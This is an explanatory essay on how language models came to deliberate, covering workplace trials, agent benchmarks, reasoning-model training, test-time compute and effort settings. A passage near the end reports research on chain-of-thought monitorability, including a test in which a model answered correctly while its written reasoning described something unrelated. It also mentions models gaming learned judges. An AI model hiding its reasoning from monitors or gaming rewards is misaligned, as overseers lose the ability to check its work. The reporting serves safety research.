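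Two months later, 42 percent of the people who had been given ChatGPT had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27 percent of the others. In an earlier follow-up, users mentioned recommendation letters, replies to customers, brainstorming, rough drafts of emails and editing. Hardly any of these are the kind of task on which Sprague and colleagues found a benefit, although people who write for a living will naturally report a lot of writing. About a third of the non-users said ChatGPT was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their own customers or products, which a longer chain of thought would not have supplied.

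One company benefited from a language model well before chain-of-thought prompting existed. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a firm that sells business software. The firm introduced a tool built on GPT-3 that suggested replies and relevant technical documents while workers chatted with customers. Workers got access in different months, partly because the supplier had only two people to train them, so the researchers could compare workers who had the tool with those who didn't yet.

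With access, workers solved 15 percent more problems per hour, up from about 2.0 to 2.3. Most of the increase appeared in the first month. Less skilled workers gained 30 percent. The most skilled workers gained little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

Most of the rollout took place between the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, about a year before Wei and colleagues published their method, so chain-of-thought prompting can hardly have caused the gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe support chats as "pattern-matching problems". If a customer can't log in, for example, caps lock may be on. The supplier had trained the model on the firm's past chats and given extra weight to those of the firm's best workers, so the tool probably worked largely by passing on their habits.

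The workers remained in charge of the conversation, including diagnosing the fault, which took up most of a typical 40-minute chat. The tool made them faster, but the share of problems they solved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment at Alibaba, similarly found that AI assistance improved the interaction with customers but not how often their problems were resolved.

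Programming is harder to judge. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. In May and June 2022, they asked 95 freelancers to write a simple web server that passed 12 tests. Among those who finished, people with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and people without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8 percent. The trial was small, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 89 percent.

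Writing a simple web server is a routine exercise, and Copilot's model, Codex, had probably seen a great many examples in training. Familiar patterns seem enough to explain the result, though the trial can't rule out some contribution from reasoning. One could argue that Codex was writing out its reasoning, since a program is a list of steps. But the programmer wanted the code itself, and the computer carried out the steps. The same division of labour worked best in the GSM8K experiments.

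AI did harm in one trial, the one where deliberation mattered most. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports this experiment, which tested the April 2023 version of GPT-4 with 758 management consultants. About half of them developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, ranging from brainstorming to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed more tasks and worked about 25 percent faster, and graders rated their answers about 30 percent higher.

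The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The correct answer depended on details in the interview notes, although a spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. Of the consultants without AI, 84 percent got it right, compared with 71 percent of those with GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who also received a short introduction to writing prompts. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. But graders who did not know the correct answer found the recommendations of consultants with GPT-4 more persuasive.

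As in the bat-and-ball problem, the obvious answer was wrong, and GPT-4 steered people towards it even though it could write out steps. The researchers chose the case because GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the result does not show how common such cases are. It does show that being able to produce a chain of thought was not enough to make the model dependable when an obvious answer needed checking.

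Language models were clearly useful by 2023, but step-by-step reasoning explains little of the gain in these trials. Two more likely causes are instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what a request asks instead of just continuing the text, and the chat interface, which let people use a model without knowing how to prompt it.

### Long chains of decisions

In all of these trials, a person could reject a bad suggestion. During 2023, developers also built agents, programs in which a language model chooses an action, such as clicking a link or running a command, receives the result and then chooses the next action. Deliberation should matter more for agents, because one bad decision can spoil the later steps.

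*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on 812 tasks in working copies of websites, including a shop and a forum. One task was to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan an efficient route between them on a map, and add the route to the right page of a software project. The best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41 percent of the tasks, while people completed 78.24 percent.

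If a typical task takes ten independent decisions that all have to be right, the agent got about 82 percent of its decisions right and people got about 98 percent. An agent can therefore get most decisions right and still be of little use without supervision.

The agents did poorly even though Zhou and colleagues had used techniques such as reasoning before acting, so a lack of written reasoning did not fully explain the results. The researchers suspected that the models lacked other abilities, such as actively exploring a site and recovering from failure. People usually notice when they are on the wrong page and go back. The software around the model also made a large difference. In a comparison of WebArena results in *WebOperator* (2025), one agent that used GPT-4 completed 15.0 percent of the tasks and another completed 35.5 percent.

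Language models did even worse at fixing real software. *SWE-bench* (2023) consists of 2,294 real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and files from the project, and has to write changes that fix it, often in several files. In the first tests, which did not use agents, the model wrote each fix in a single attempt and could not run the code. Claude 2, the best model tested, fixed 1.96 percent of the problems. Copilot had more than halved the time that freelancers needed to write a small new program, but in that trial a programmer decided what to write and judged whether it worked.

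*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are tedious for people but not conceptually difficult. One of the easiest asks how many patients enrolled in a particular acne trial, according to a US government health website. Questions at the middle level generally take five to ten steps, and the hardest can take any number. Each question has a single short answer, so a program can mark it. People need about 6 to 17 minutes per question.

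The systems tested on GAIA included AutoGPT, a widely publicised open-source program from 2023 that ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a goal set by the user. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists its results alongside those of other systems:

| System | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4, with a person choosing its tools for each question | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% |
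| AutoGPT, using GPT-4 | 15.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.7% | 1.9% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Search engine | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |

AutoGPT's loop added one percentage point to GPT-4's average, and it helped only on the easiest questions. Having a person choose the tools added more than ten points. AutoGPT gave the model many extra steps, but the model had to choose each one well, and no one corrected its mistakes. Under the missing-piece argument, the gain was small because at least one necessary ability was still weak.

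Agents now score far higher on such tests. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed a score of 64.8 percent on GAIA's public questions, and agents have improved a great deal since.

### "Only have a System 1"

Researchers who worked with the best models of 2023 did not think that chain-of-thought prompting had given language models System 2. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of GPT-4. They compared the model with Kahneman's account and concluded that it had fast thinking but not slow thinking. It lacked a component to oversee the fast process and organise its use. Such oversight requires more than writing out steps, because a model can write a long chain without checking whether it is making progress.

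Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the same diagnosis in a one-hour introduction to language models, which Willison (2023) recommended on his blog on 23 November. Karpathy wrote on one slide that language models "currently only have a System 1". His examples of System 2 were multiplying 17 by 24 and playing competition chess, in which a player keeps track of a tree of possible moves instead of relying on the moves that come to mind quickly, as in speed chess. He wanted models to "convert time to accuracy", so that a user willing to wait longer would get a better answer.

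Taken literally, the slide was too strong, because a chain of thought already converted a little time into accuracy, as did voting among 40 chains. But on some problems, such as the Game of 24, even a vote among 100 chains added little. Tree of Thoughts did much better there, but it needed a procedure that people had adapted to each kind of problem. Karpathy showed it as an example of what he had in mind.

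He also pointed to AlphaGo, which had learned first by imitating expert players and then by playing against itself. Language models had mostly been trained only in the first way, on text that people had written. The second stage was harder to reproduce because most uses of language have no clear result, like a win or a loss, to learn from.

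## What changed when models were trained to deliberate?

Researchers got around the problem that Andrej Karpathy described in late 2023 by starting with verifiable tasks, which have a clear result to learn from. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that an OpenAI project called RLSlow had already produced its first convincing results in mid-2023.

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of a model called o1. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to write a long chain of thought before answering, but gave few details of the method. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that rewarded outputs become more probable. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and released its models for anyone to download. Systems like o1 and R1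 are called reasoning models.

A model prompted to think step by step imitates the worked solutions that people write, which tend to leave out the dead ends. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that training on more of these solutions would limit a model, because people often omit the steps where they check a result or change their approach. They therefore rewarded the model for reaching the right answer and put almost no constraints on its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) adds that a prompted chain of thought is under the same pressure to look helpful as the model's other output, whereas a reasoning model's chain can be part of the computation that produces the answer.

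### Eight tries at one question

DeepSeek started from a model that had learned only to predict text. To turn it into R1-Zero, the first of its reasoning models, the researchers repeated four steps:

1. They give the model a question with a checkable answer and ask it to write its reasoning first and its answer second, each between its own pair of markers.
2. The model writes 16 separate responses, which differ because the software picks tokens partly at random.
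3. A program checks each final answer, by comparing it with the known result in maths or by running tests on code. Correct answers earn a reward, and so does using the markers properly.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less probable.

DeepSeek did not grade the individual steps of the reasoning. It also chose not to use a second neural network to judge the responses, because in large training runs the model tends to find ways to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem.

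The fourth step needs a number for how much better a response did than the others for the same question. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization, calls this number the advantage. For response *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, it is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

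| Correct responses out of eight | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None to penalise |

A rare success therefore has more influence than a routine one. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method can work only if the original model sometimes gets the answer right. If it succeeds once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 attempts will include a success only about 15 percent of the time.

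The training then tries to increase the average, over the group, of

min(*ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢ)*A*ᵢ) − *β* × drift

where *ρ*ᵢ is the response's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. If a correct response with an advantage of 1.73 becomes 10 percent more probable, *ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ rises to 1.90. The clip function keeps *ρ*ᵢ within set limits, so the model gains nothing by making a successful response still more probable in the same update. The last term penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself, with *β* setting the size of the penalty.

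Every part of a response gets the same advantage. If the model makes an error and then corrects it, the whole response earns as much credit as one with no errors, so the model can learn to backtrack without anyone showing it how. Expert iteration had trained Hex networks in a similar loop, but those networks imitated better moves found by a tree search, while the language model learns from its own more successful attempts.

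### "Wait, wait. Wait."

OpenAI and DeepSeek tested their models on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying round for the US mathematics olympiad. The exam has 15 questions, and each answer is a whole number, so a program can mark it. The table shows the percentage of questions solved with one attempt and with a vote among many attempts (64 for OpenAI's models and 16 for DeepSeek's).

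| Model | One attempt | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model at the time | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview, the early version released in September 2024 | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| R1-Zero at the start of reinforcement learning | 15.6% | Not given |
| R1-Zero at the end | 77.9% | 86.7% |

OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-4o's score as 12 percent in the text but 9.3 percent in its table. Voting added only four points to GPT-4o's score because its most common answer was usually wrong. Training changed which answers were common. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of this training, since OpenAI did not say what else differed between the two models. R1-Zero's scores are better evidence because they come from the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

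R1-Zero improved over 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, or about 5.3 million responses in all. Its responses grew steadily longer, reaching thousands of tokens, although the training did not reward length. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the average length jumped, presumably because the old limit had cut off some responses.

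The model also began to go back over its work. In one example from partway through training, it squared both sides of an equation with nested square roots, reached a messy fourth-degree equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back to the original equation. DeepSeek found that the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in such passages during training.

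In the Game of 24, GPT-4 needed outside software to abandon a bad line of reasoning, but a model that has learned to backtrack can do this within a single chain of thought. This provides some of the oversight that Bubeck and colleagues found missing from GPT-4. R1 also learned to roughly match the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem, though it still overthought some easy questions.

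R1-Zero was nevertheless a poor assistant. It sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning, and it followed only 46.6 percent of the prompts in a test of precise instructions. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the same base model. It trained the model on thousands of readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training that included writing and other general tasks.

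The finished model scored 79.8 percent on AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero. But it scored 83.3 percent for following instructions, and on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, it scored 87.6 against R1-Zero's 24.7. Most of the improvement in these two scores came from stages of training other than the one that had produced the deliberation.

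OpenAI found a similar split when it asked people to compare anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o. They strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, programming and maths, but not for some language tasks.

### New ability or better odds?

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues tested the question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving models many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

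pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The trained models did better when *k* was small, as expected, but the base models they had started from did better when *k* was large. This held across several model families and training methods, and on problems in maths, programming and visual reasoning.

An invented example with two problems shows how the order can reverse. The base model sometimes solves problem A and very rarely solves problem B. After training, it solves A reliably but no longer solves B.

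| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| Trained | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

The trained model solves three times as many problems as the base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but fewer when each gets 256. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities came from their base models and were limited by them. They found that distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, could add new patterns of reasoning.

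DeepSeek's own account partly supports them. Its base model was trained on a great deal of mathematical reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The researchers thought this let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. Pachocki also describes the training as "unlocking" a capability that models already had.

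Lucky guesses can inflate this measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 63 percent chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,000 attempts. The argument doesn't depend only on the measure, though, because Yue and colleagues also examined the reasoning itself and found that the base models could already produce the solutions the trained models wrote.

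But a language model gives some probability to almost any text, so "could produce" is a matter of degree. Before its training, AlphaGo Zero would eventually have played any brilliant sequence of moves by chance, but that doesn't mean it could already play Go. The finding about language models is stronger because the base models succeeded within a number of attempts that researchers could run.

Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. Liu, Diao and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia reported in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training on a wider mix of tasks enabled a small model to solve problems that its base model failed to solve in any number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its base model's abilities, in this case with a curriculum that starts with easier problems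 and moves on to harder ones. This might help because, under the advantage formula, the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If training on easier problems raises its chance of solving a harder one from zero to one in a hundred, it can start to learn from the harder problem too.

The two sides may be describing different kinds of training. A short run on problems that the base model sometimes solves can do little except make the model more reliable. A longer run can build on what the model learned earlier, as the Hex programs did when each improved network guided a better search. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on the largest commercial models, so the results so far don't show how much of the improvement in those models is of each kind.

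Of the two, reliability may matter more to users. A bookkeeper can't do much with a program that gives her 256 different totals, even if one of them is right. Many attempts are useful mainly when something can check them automatically. For example, OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With the 50 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. With 10,000, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. Most jobs have nothing like the olympiad's automatic marking, so users need the first answer to be right.

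The dispute also affects the missing-piece argument. If base models could already reason their way to many of these answers, but only occasionally, then training strengthened a weak ability rather than supplying a missing one. That is closer to Christiano's picture, in which worse versions come first. Usefulness could still rise abruptly if it depended on the first answer being right.

### Deliberation that nobody writes down

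OpenAI first offered o1 alongside GPT-4o, as a separate model for hard problems. It has since marked o1 for retirement, and reasoning has become a standard part of general models. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, writes emails and operates a computer as well as solving maths problems. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's training in much the same terms as o1's, saying that reinforcement learning teaches the model to refine its thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes.

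Two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra used a technique that would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique is called recurrent depth, and a network that uses it is a looped transformer.

A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers more than once before producing each token. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model whose 22 layers run twice. Each token goes through 44 layers of processing, but the model stores parameters for only 22. This saves memory, though it takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers.

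When a model writes out a chain of thought, it has to turn the last layer's result into a word before feeding it back to the first layer. A looped transformer feeds the result back as a long list of numbers, which people cannot read directly. This is deliberation in the sense that the model takes extra steps before answering, each depending on the one before, but it does not write those steps out as text.

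Researchers have also tested what extra loops improve. In an experiment that Raschka describes, a model with 3.5 billion parameters could run the same four layers a varying number of times. Its score on a test of commonsense sentence completion largely levelled off after about eight loops, while its scores on GSM8K's maths problems and on a programming test continued to rise. In another experiment, looping barely changed how much information a model could memorise but made it better at multi-step maths. Sprague and colleagues had found much the same pattern for written steps.

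OpenAI has said less about Astra's design than the reports might suggest. Pachocki responded that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka, writing about a week after the release, thought it highly likely that Astra used loops but noted that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it. A conventional network with twice as many layers as GPT-4 would also fit Pachocki's statement.

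A factor of two is small compared with the effect of a written chain, where even 40 tokens of working multiply the depth by about 40. The limit on long lists of rearrangements also remains, because a network that loops a fixed number of times still has a fixed depth.

Astra can nevertheless do much more without a written chain of reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI tested it with reasoning switched off, including on tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number and so could not write out its working in the answer. OpenAI found that the range of tasks Astra could complete was "greatly expanded". Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the tasks it could complete this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long they would take a person. OpenAI has no plans to offer customers the mode with reasoning switched off.

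Pachocki attributes the improvement to better pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, rather than to recurrent depth. Astra writes shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same setting. Raschka thinks this may only mean that Astra makes fewer mistakes and needs to backtrack less. He points out that within the GPT-5.6 family, the smaller model used 80 percent more tokens than the larger one for similar performance. Hex networks similarly gained less from search as they improved.

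The change worries safety researchers because companies read chains of thought to check what their models are doing, and a written chain shows only the part of the work that the model needs to write down. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to identify an official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. It answered correctly while its chain of thought described a ceramic mug by a window and sunlight crossing a desk. That question required only recall, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning on a task it needed written steps to complete.

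Whether looping would change this depends on how many loops developers can use. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who asked whether OpenAI had set the number low for now but could easily raise it. The essay found little sign of a trend towards more loops in published research. The deepest model it found, the one with 3.5 billion parameters, trained with an average of 32 loops, while another used four and the largest so far, with 20 billion parameters, used two. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, wants companies to disclose how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, also from Redwood, proposes a measure based on the number of computing steps a model can take in sequence without writing anything down.

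## Is deliberation something a model has, or an amount it can use?

People who use a reasoning model can usually choose how much it deliberates, and they pay for every extra token. The missing-piece argument, however, depends on deliberation being something a model either has or lacks. If deliberation is instead an amount, models may have gained it gradually.

### Straight lines on a stretched axis

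When it announced o1, OpenAI published two charts of the model's AIME scores. One plotted the score against the computation used for reinforcement learning, and the other against inference compute, the computation used while the model is answering. The score rose fairly steadily in both. But the horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplied the computation instead of adding to it. Roughly,

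accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*C*)

where *C* is inference compute and *b* is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase buys. If *b* were 20, a model that scored 40 percent would need ten times as much computation to reach 60 percent and a hundred times as much to reach 80. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that such a chart can make an exponential rise in cost look like healthy progress.

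Deliberation can take a lot of time. ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on François Chollet's grid puzzles, tested o1 on 400 of them. The run took 70 hours, compared with half an hour for GPT-4o.

The chart shows o1 improving gradually with more computation, with no point at which it begins to deliberate. A large increase in computation helps somewhat more than a small one, much as extra search did for the Hex programs.

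### Fifty tries at five percent

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to ask the same question again. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty has about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in fifty tries (1 − 0.95⁵⁰, from the pass@*k* formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*).

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. (Bradley Brown is a different researcher from Noam Brown.) On SWE-bench Lite, the part of SWE-bench whose problems need changes to only one file, an open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9 percent of problems with one attempt. With 250 attempts, it fixed 56 percent at least once, while the best system at the time fixed 43 percent with a single attempt. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also fixed more problems than one attempt with GPT-4o, at less than a third of the price.

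The formula is too optimistic when applied to an average success rate. If the DeepSeek model had a 15.9 percent chance of fixing every problem, five attempts would have fixed 58 percent of them, and 250 would have fixed practically all. It actually fixed about 30 percent with five attempts. Its chance must have been good on some problems and close to zero on others, but a smooth overall curve doesn't show this variation. Pythia, a family of older models, solved no problems in a competitive programming set, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

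Fifty attempts also help only if someone can recognise the right one. Tests can do this for programs, but imperfectly, since 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. Maths problems in ordinary language have no such check. On one set of these, a small Llama model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9 percent of the problems in 100 attempts, and to 98.4 percent in 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues had to choose one answer per problem, by a vote or with a second network that scored the attempts, their best result rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent over the same range.

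Generating many answers helps more when the method for choosing among them is better. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score to 93 percent by generating 1,000 answers per problem and ranking them with a trained scoring function. That was ten points higher than the score it got by taking a vote among answers.

### Revise or start again?

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) looked for the best way to use a fixed amount of inference compute on a maths problem. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition problems, sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one. The model could revise one answer repeatedly or write several separate answers, and a second network then picked the best.

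On easy problems, using all the computation for revisions worked best, probably because the first attempt was already close. Harder problems needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts, and nothing helped much on the hardest. Choosing the method by difficulty gave results as good as picking the best of many separate answers, with as little as a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to estimate each problem's difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem.

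More search sometimes lowered accuracy. In one method, the second network scored every step and the search kept the partial solutions with the highest scores. On easy problems, accuracy fell as this search got larger, because it began to find solutions that scored well but were wrong. Some were only a step or two long, and others ended in pointless repetition.

Snell and colleagues also compared extra deliberation with a larger model. A model with *M* times as many parameters costs *M* times as much to train and to run. For the same total, the original model can use

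*M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R*

times as much inference compute, where *R* is the number of tokens the model generates in use divided by the number it was trained on. The 3 appears because training takes about six operations per parameter per token, while generating text takes two.

In the comparison, *M* was about 14. With light use (*R* = 0.16), the smaller model can deliberate about 258 times as much for the same total compute. With heavy use (*R* = 22), it can deliberate only about 16 times as much. Extra deliberation generally worked better on easy and medium problems or with light use, while the larger model worked better on hard problems or with heavy use. Deliberation could therefore replace some training, but mostly on problems the model could already sometimes solve.

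The best method also depends on the model. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared several methods on eight open models and found that none was best in every case. But for a given type of model, the best achievable score kept rising with more test-time compute.

### Six settings on a menu

Most users set a model's reasoning effort, which controls how much it deliberates before answering, rather than choosing among these methods. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, which comes in three sizes with roughly five or six effort settings each. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists the settings for the flagship, Sol, as none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max.

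*Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* gives Sol's scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks:

| Reasoning effort | Index score | Cost per task | Cost of each extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 51 | $0.18 | |
| Medium | 56 | $0.29 | 2 cents |
| High | 57 | $0.43 | 14 cents |
| Xhigh | 59 | $0.63 | 10 cents |
| Max | 61 | $0.95 | 16 cents |

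Each setting costs about one and a half times as much as the one before, but the first step up brings half of the total gain. (Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly different figures at launch, 59 points and $1.04 per task at maximum effort.) Raschka notes that a smaller model at high effort can match the score of a larger one at low effort, so users can choose either.

Developers have to train a model to respond to these settings. They put an effort label in the prompt during reinforcement learning and charge the model for the tokens it writes. OpenAI has not published its method, but Raschka thinks that the company Thinking Machines used something like this for its model Inkling:

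reward = score − *λ*(*e*) × tokens

where *e* is the requested effort and *λ*(*e*) is the price per token, which is higher when the effort is lower. Suppose another 2,000 tokens of reasoning would raise the chance of a correct answer from 70 to 80 percent, which adds 0.1 to the expected score. At a price of 0.0001 per token, the extra reasoning costs 0.2, and the model learns to stop. At a tenth of that price it costs 0.02, and the model learns to continue. Inkling's effort setting is a number between 0 and 1, so users can adjust it almost continuously.

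The Chinese company Moonshot used stricter budgets for Kimi K3. On a simple problem with a checkable answer, a correct response normally earned a reward of 1, but any response over its token budget got −1. Moonshot trained nine specialist models, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of work, then trained a single model to reproduce the behaviour of all nine.

Training with a fixed budget can also leave a model so adapted to short solutions that it no longer benefits from extra time, as Moonshot found with an earlier model. The developers alternated between training phases with and without a limit, which cut the number of tokens by 25 to 30 percent with little change in scores.

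### Worth ten times the training

Almost a year after o1 appeared, the research group Epoch AI estimated how much more training computation GPT-4o would have needed to match it. The researchers fitted a curve relating the scores of OpenAI's earlier models to the computation used to train them. They found the computation at which the curve reached o1's score, then divided it by the amount used for GPT-4o. The result, which Epoch AI calls a compute-equivalent gain, was about 9 on a test of PhD-level science questions. Across several models and tests, the gains ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20 percent to the training computation.

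Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, let users turn extended thinking on or off, which made it possible to separate the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking. Epoch AI treated it as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. On that assumption, the improvement with extended thinking off came from the training, and any further improvement with it on came from longer thinking. The two contributions were roughly equal. Because they multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each.

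The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of training from that of deliberation. Even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so the share credited to training includes some extra deliberation. The two models may also have differed in other ways, and Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. But if they are roughly right, about half of the gain came from the amount of deliberation, which users could adjust, and the rest from something the model had learned.

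About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models were barely better at writing fiction or at guessing where someone had taken a photograph.

### When a quick answer will do

Some decisions need hardly any deliberation. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on tens of thousands of these, such as whether a message is phishing or whether a software patch fixes a problem. Some of the models were built only for such decisions. They produce a probability for each option in a single forward pass, without writing any text.

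| Model | How it decides | Accuracy | Typical time | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reasons first, at its lowest effort | 81.1% | 2.3 seconds | $10.38 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Writes an answer without reasoning | 71.2% | 1.3 seconds | $0.14 |
| Jev | One pass, no text | 72.6% | 0.3 seconds | $0.05 |

Opus cost more than 70 times as much as Luna and about 200 times as much as Jev. Opus's lead of eight to ten points can't all be due to deliberation, because Opus is also a different model.

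For a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning within four open models. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, all four became more accurate, with Qwen3.8-27B rising from 70.2 to 75.6 percent. But a little reasoning could be worse than none. With a limit of 128 tokens, one model's accuracy fell from 69.7 to 56.3 percent, perhaps because the limit cut off its reasoning before it had made useful progress.

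More reasoning also made Qwen3.8-27B overconfident. Its average confidence in its answers rose from 81 to 97 percent, far more than its accuracy did. Its average Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430, even though it was right more often. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the correct ones, so lower is better. With two options, a wrong answer scores 1.88 at 97 percent confidence, compared with 1.31 at 81 percent.

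This matters for routing, in which a fast model answers first and passes a question to a slower one when its confidence is low. Roitman describes several such arrangements. If Jev handled every decision and passed the least certain fifth to Opus, 1,000 decisions would cost about $2.13 instead of $10.38. But the fast model's confidence has to be lower on the questions it is likely to get wrong. Gemma-4-31B, an open model that was right 73.9 percent of the time, gave its chosen option a probability of at least 99.9 percent on 87 percent of the questions, so it would rarely pass one on.

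Extra effort can also be counterproductive on larger jobs. *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol inspected a programming problem, revised its plan, inspected the problem again and produced another plan instead of the requested change.

Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, tested whether a quick style suits some questions better. They wrote 2,000 questions, each with one intuitive and one analytical answer of about the same length, and trained copies of two small models to prefer one kind or the other. The analytical versions did better at arithmetic, by more than seven percentage points on one test. The intuitive versions did better on common sense, but usually by about one point or less. The scores of seven versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds fell smoothly in between.

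These results are better evidence about style than about amounts of computation. The intuitive answers also included some poor reasoning, such as recommending a diet because celebrities follow it. One analytical version lost almost seven points on a commonsense test, which is the clearest sign that deliberation can hurt performance.

### Learning to use the extra steps

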